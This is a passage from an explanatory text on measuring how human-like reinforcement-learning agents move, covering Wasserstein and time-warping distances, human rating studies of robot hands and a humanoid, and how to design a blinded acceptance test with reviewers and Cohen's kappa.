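The *Wasserstein distance* ignores order altogether. It measures how far one would have to shift a collection of values, on average, to turn it into another. For two lists of $n$ numbers, one sorts both lists and averages the gaps:

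$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\right|$$

where $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$th smallest values. This can miss a twitch completely. An officer who looks right and then back might turn the camera by +20, +20, −20 and −20 degrees. The twitching agent turns it by +20, −20, +20 and −20. The sorted lists are identical, so the distance is zero. Dynamic time warping gives 40 degrees here, but it has a blind spot of its own. If it compares only positions, an agent that freezes for ten seconds in the middle of a search can still match a person's route perfectly.

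Luqman and colleagues calculated both distances for their simulated robot hands and asked 22 people to tell the agents from a person. They converted the distances to similarity scores, where a higher score means closer to people.

| Agent | Time-warping similarity | Wasserstein similarity | Trials in which judges took it for the person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RLPD with HiMAQ | 0.62 | 0.65 | 43% |
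| IQL with HiMAQ | 0.67 | 0.65 | 38% |
| SAC with HiMAQ | 0.63 | 0.63 | 34% |
| RLPD | 0.11 | 0.09 | 25% |
| SAC | −0.50 | −0.16 | 18% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.38 | 13% |

Both distances separate the agents that HiMAQ restricts to human movements from the unrestricted agents, but they are much less useful within each group. For example, of the three unrestricted agents, plain IQL was closest to people on both measures but fooled judges least often. Judges said the IQL agents touched objects with a precision and force that felt mechanical. Each agent had only about 53 trials, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and Luqman and colleagues acknowledge doing no formal significance testing.

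The choice of recordings also affects the similarity scores. Each agent was compared with about three recordings per task, so one that moved like a person who wasn't in those recordings could score badly. Human recordings can also look odd. One judge rejected a real person's attempt because the hand overshot its target twice, a side effect of controlling it remotely.

These distances are best for sorting through large numbers of policies and noticing when a new version has suddenly moved away from human behaviour. People should then judge the few policies that remain after the sorting.

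### Separate questions about success and behaviour

The first section described a simulated humanoid, FB-CPR, that earned much less reward than another agent, TD3, but looked far more human. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* measured human-likeness by showing raters the two agents side by side, unnamed and in random order. The raters said whether each agent had done what the instruction asked, such as standing with one hand at hip height and the other above the head. They then chose the more human-like agent, or answered "both" or "neither".

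The preference for FB-CPR also held in two other sets of tasks. In one, the humanoid had to reach 50 different poses. By the benchmark's measure, TD3 nearly always succeeded and FB-CPR succeeded in 48% of attempts, yet raters found FB-CPR more human-like in 69% of cases and TD3 in 6%. The other set combined walking with holding the arms at particular heights. TD3's average return was 181 and FB-CPR's was 133, but about 98% of raters found FB-CPR more natural.

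Raters sometimes called FB-CPR human-like even when they thought it had failed the task. If they had been asked only which agent was better, they would have had to combine their judgements of task success and movement, and nobody could have separated the two from their answers. A designer who asked only about human-likeness might approve an agent that moves like a human but fails the task.

The raters never compared either agent with a person, so their answers show which agent was more human-like but not whether FB-CPR would pass a test like the one given to the navigation agent. The researchers report that FB-CPR sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing.

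Recordings of people are also a more realistic standard than perfection, since even people lost about a quarter of their comparisons in Guo and colleagues' ranking of robot hands.

### Running the test

If the goal is to test acceptance of the agent that searches for keys, the designer should mainly ask officers whether they would accept its search from a colleague. The designer can also ask which runs look human, but an officer may know that a machine carried out the search and still be happy to work with it.

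A program records whether the agent found the keys, and the officers judge only its conduct. BIRD's raters likewise scored completion and naturalness separately.

As in the sessions for writing the specification, the officers should see failures and successes, mixed with unlabelled human runs. Every video needs the same camera view and editing, because small differences can reveal which runs are human. Milani and colleagues had to trim the ends of their human videos because players had stopped the recordings by hand and left a few extra seconds. The person who runs the session also shouldn't know which runs are human.

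The designer writes down the margin, the number of runs and the rules for excluding answers before anyone watches a video. It is reasonable to discard nonsensical or copied answers, as Milani and colleagues did, but choosing the rules afterwards could change the result.

Suppose the test allows the agent's acceptance rate to be at most 10 points below people's. It needs no upper limit, because a higher acceptance rate is no reason to reject the agent. The officers accept 92% of human runs and 88% of the agent's. With 100 runs of each kind, the 90% interval for the difference extends to 11 points below people's rate, so the agent fails. With 200 of each, it extends to only 9 points below, so the agent passes.

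Where several officers judge the same runs, a simple percentage of agreement can mislead if most runs are acceptable. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two officers each accept 80% of runs and agree on 85%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is much weaker agreement than 85% suggests. If kappa stays low after the officers have discussed their disagreements, they probably don't share a single standard for the agent to meet.

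Who should judge the agent depends on whose acceptance matters. In the navigation test, experience with games did not predict accuracy. Milani and colleagues suggest this is because nearly everyone knows how people walk, but they expect experience to matter more in the full game. Crowd workers could probably tell whether a searching agent's camera movements look odd, but they couldn't tell whether it has searched a room in the order other officers rely on. The final panel should consist of officers who had no part in revising the reward. It should have more than three members, because the habits of the three officers who helped write the specification may not be typical.

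Video can hide faults such as the care robot's excessive force, so the designer can display contact force beside each recording. The human runs must have the same display, or viewers could tell which runs are the agent's.

An officer watching a recording also can't see how the agent would react if someone stepped into its path. Milani and colleagues suggest letting judges interrupt an agent or change the camera angle. They also cite earlier game tests in which people had to play and judge at the same time, and some neglected one task for the other. In a live trial, the officers should therefore search the room with the agent first and fill in the form afterwards.
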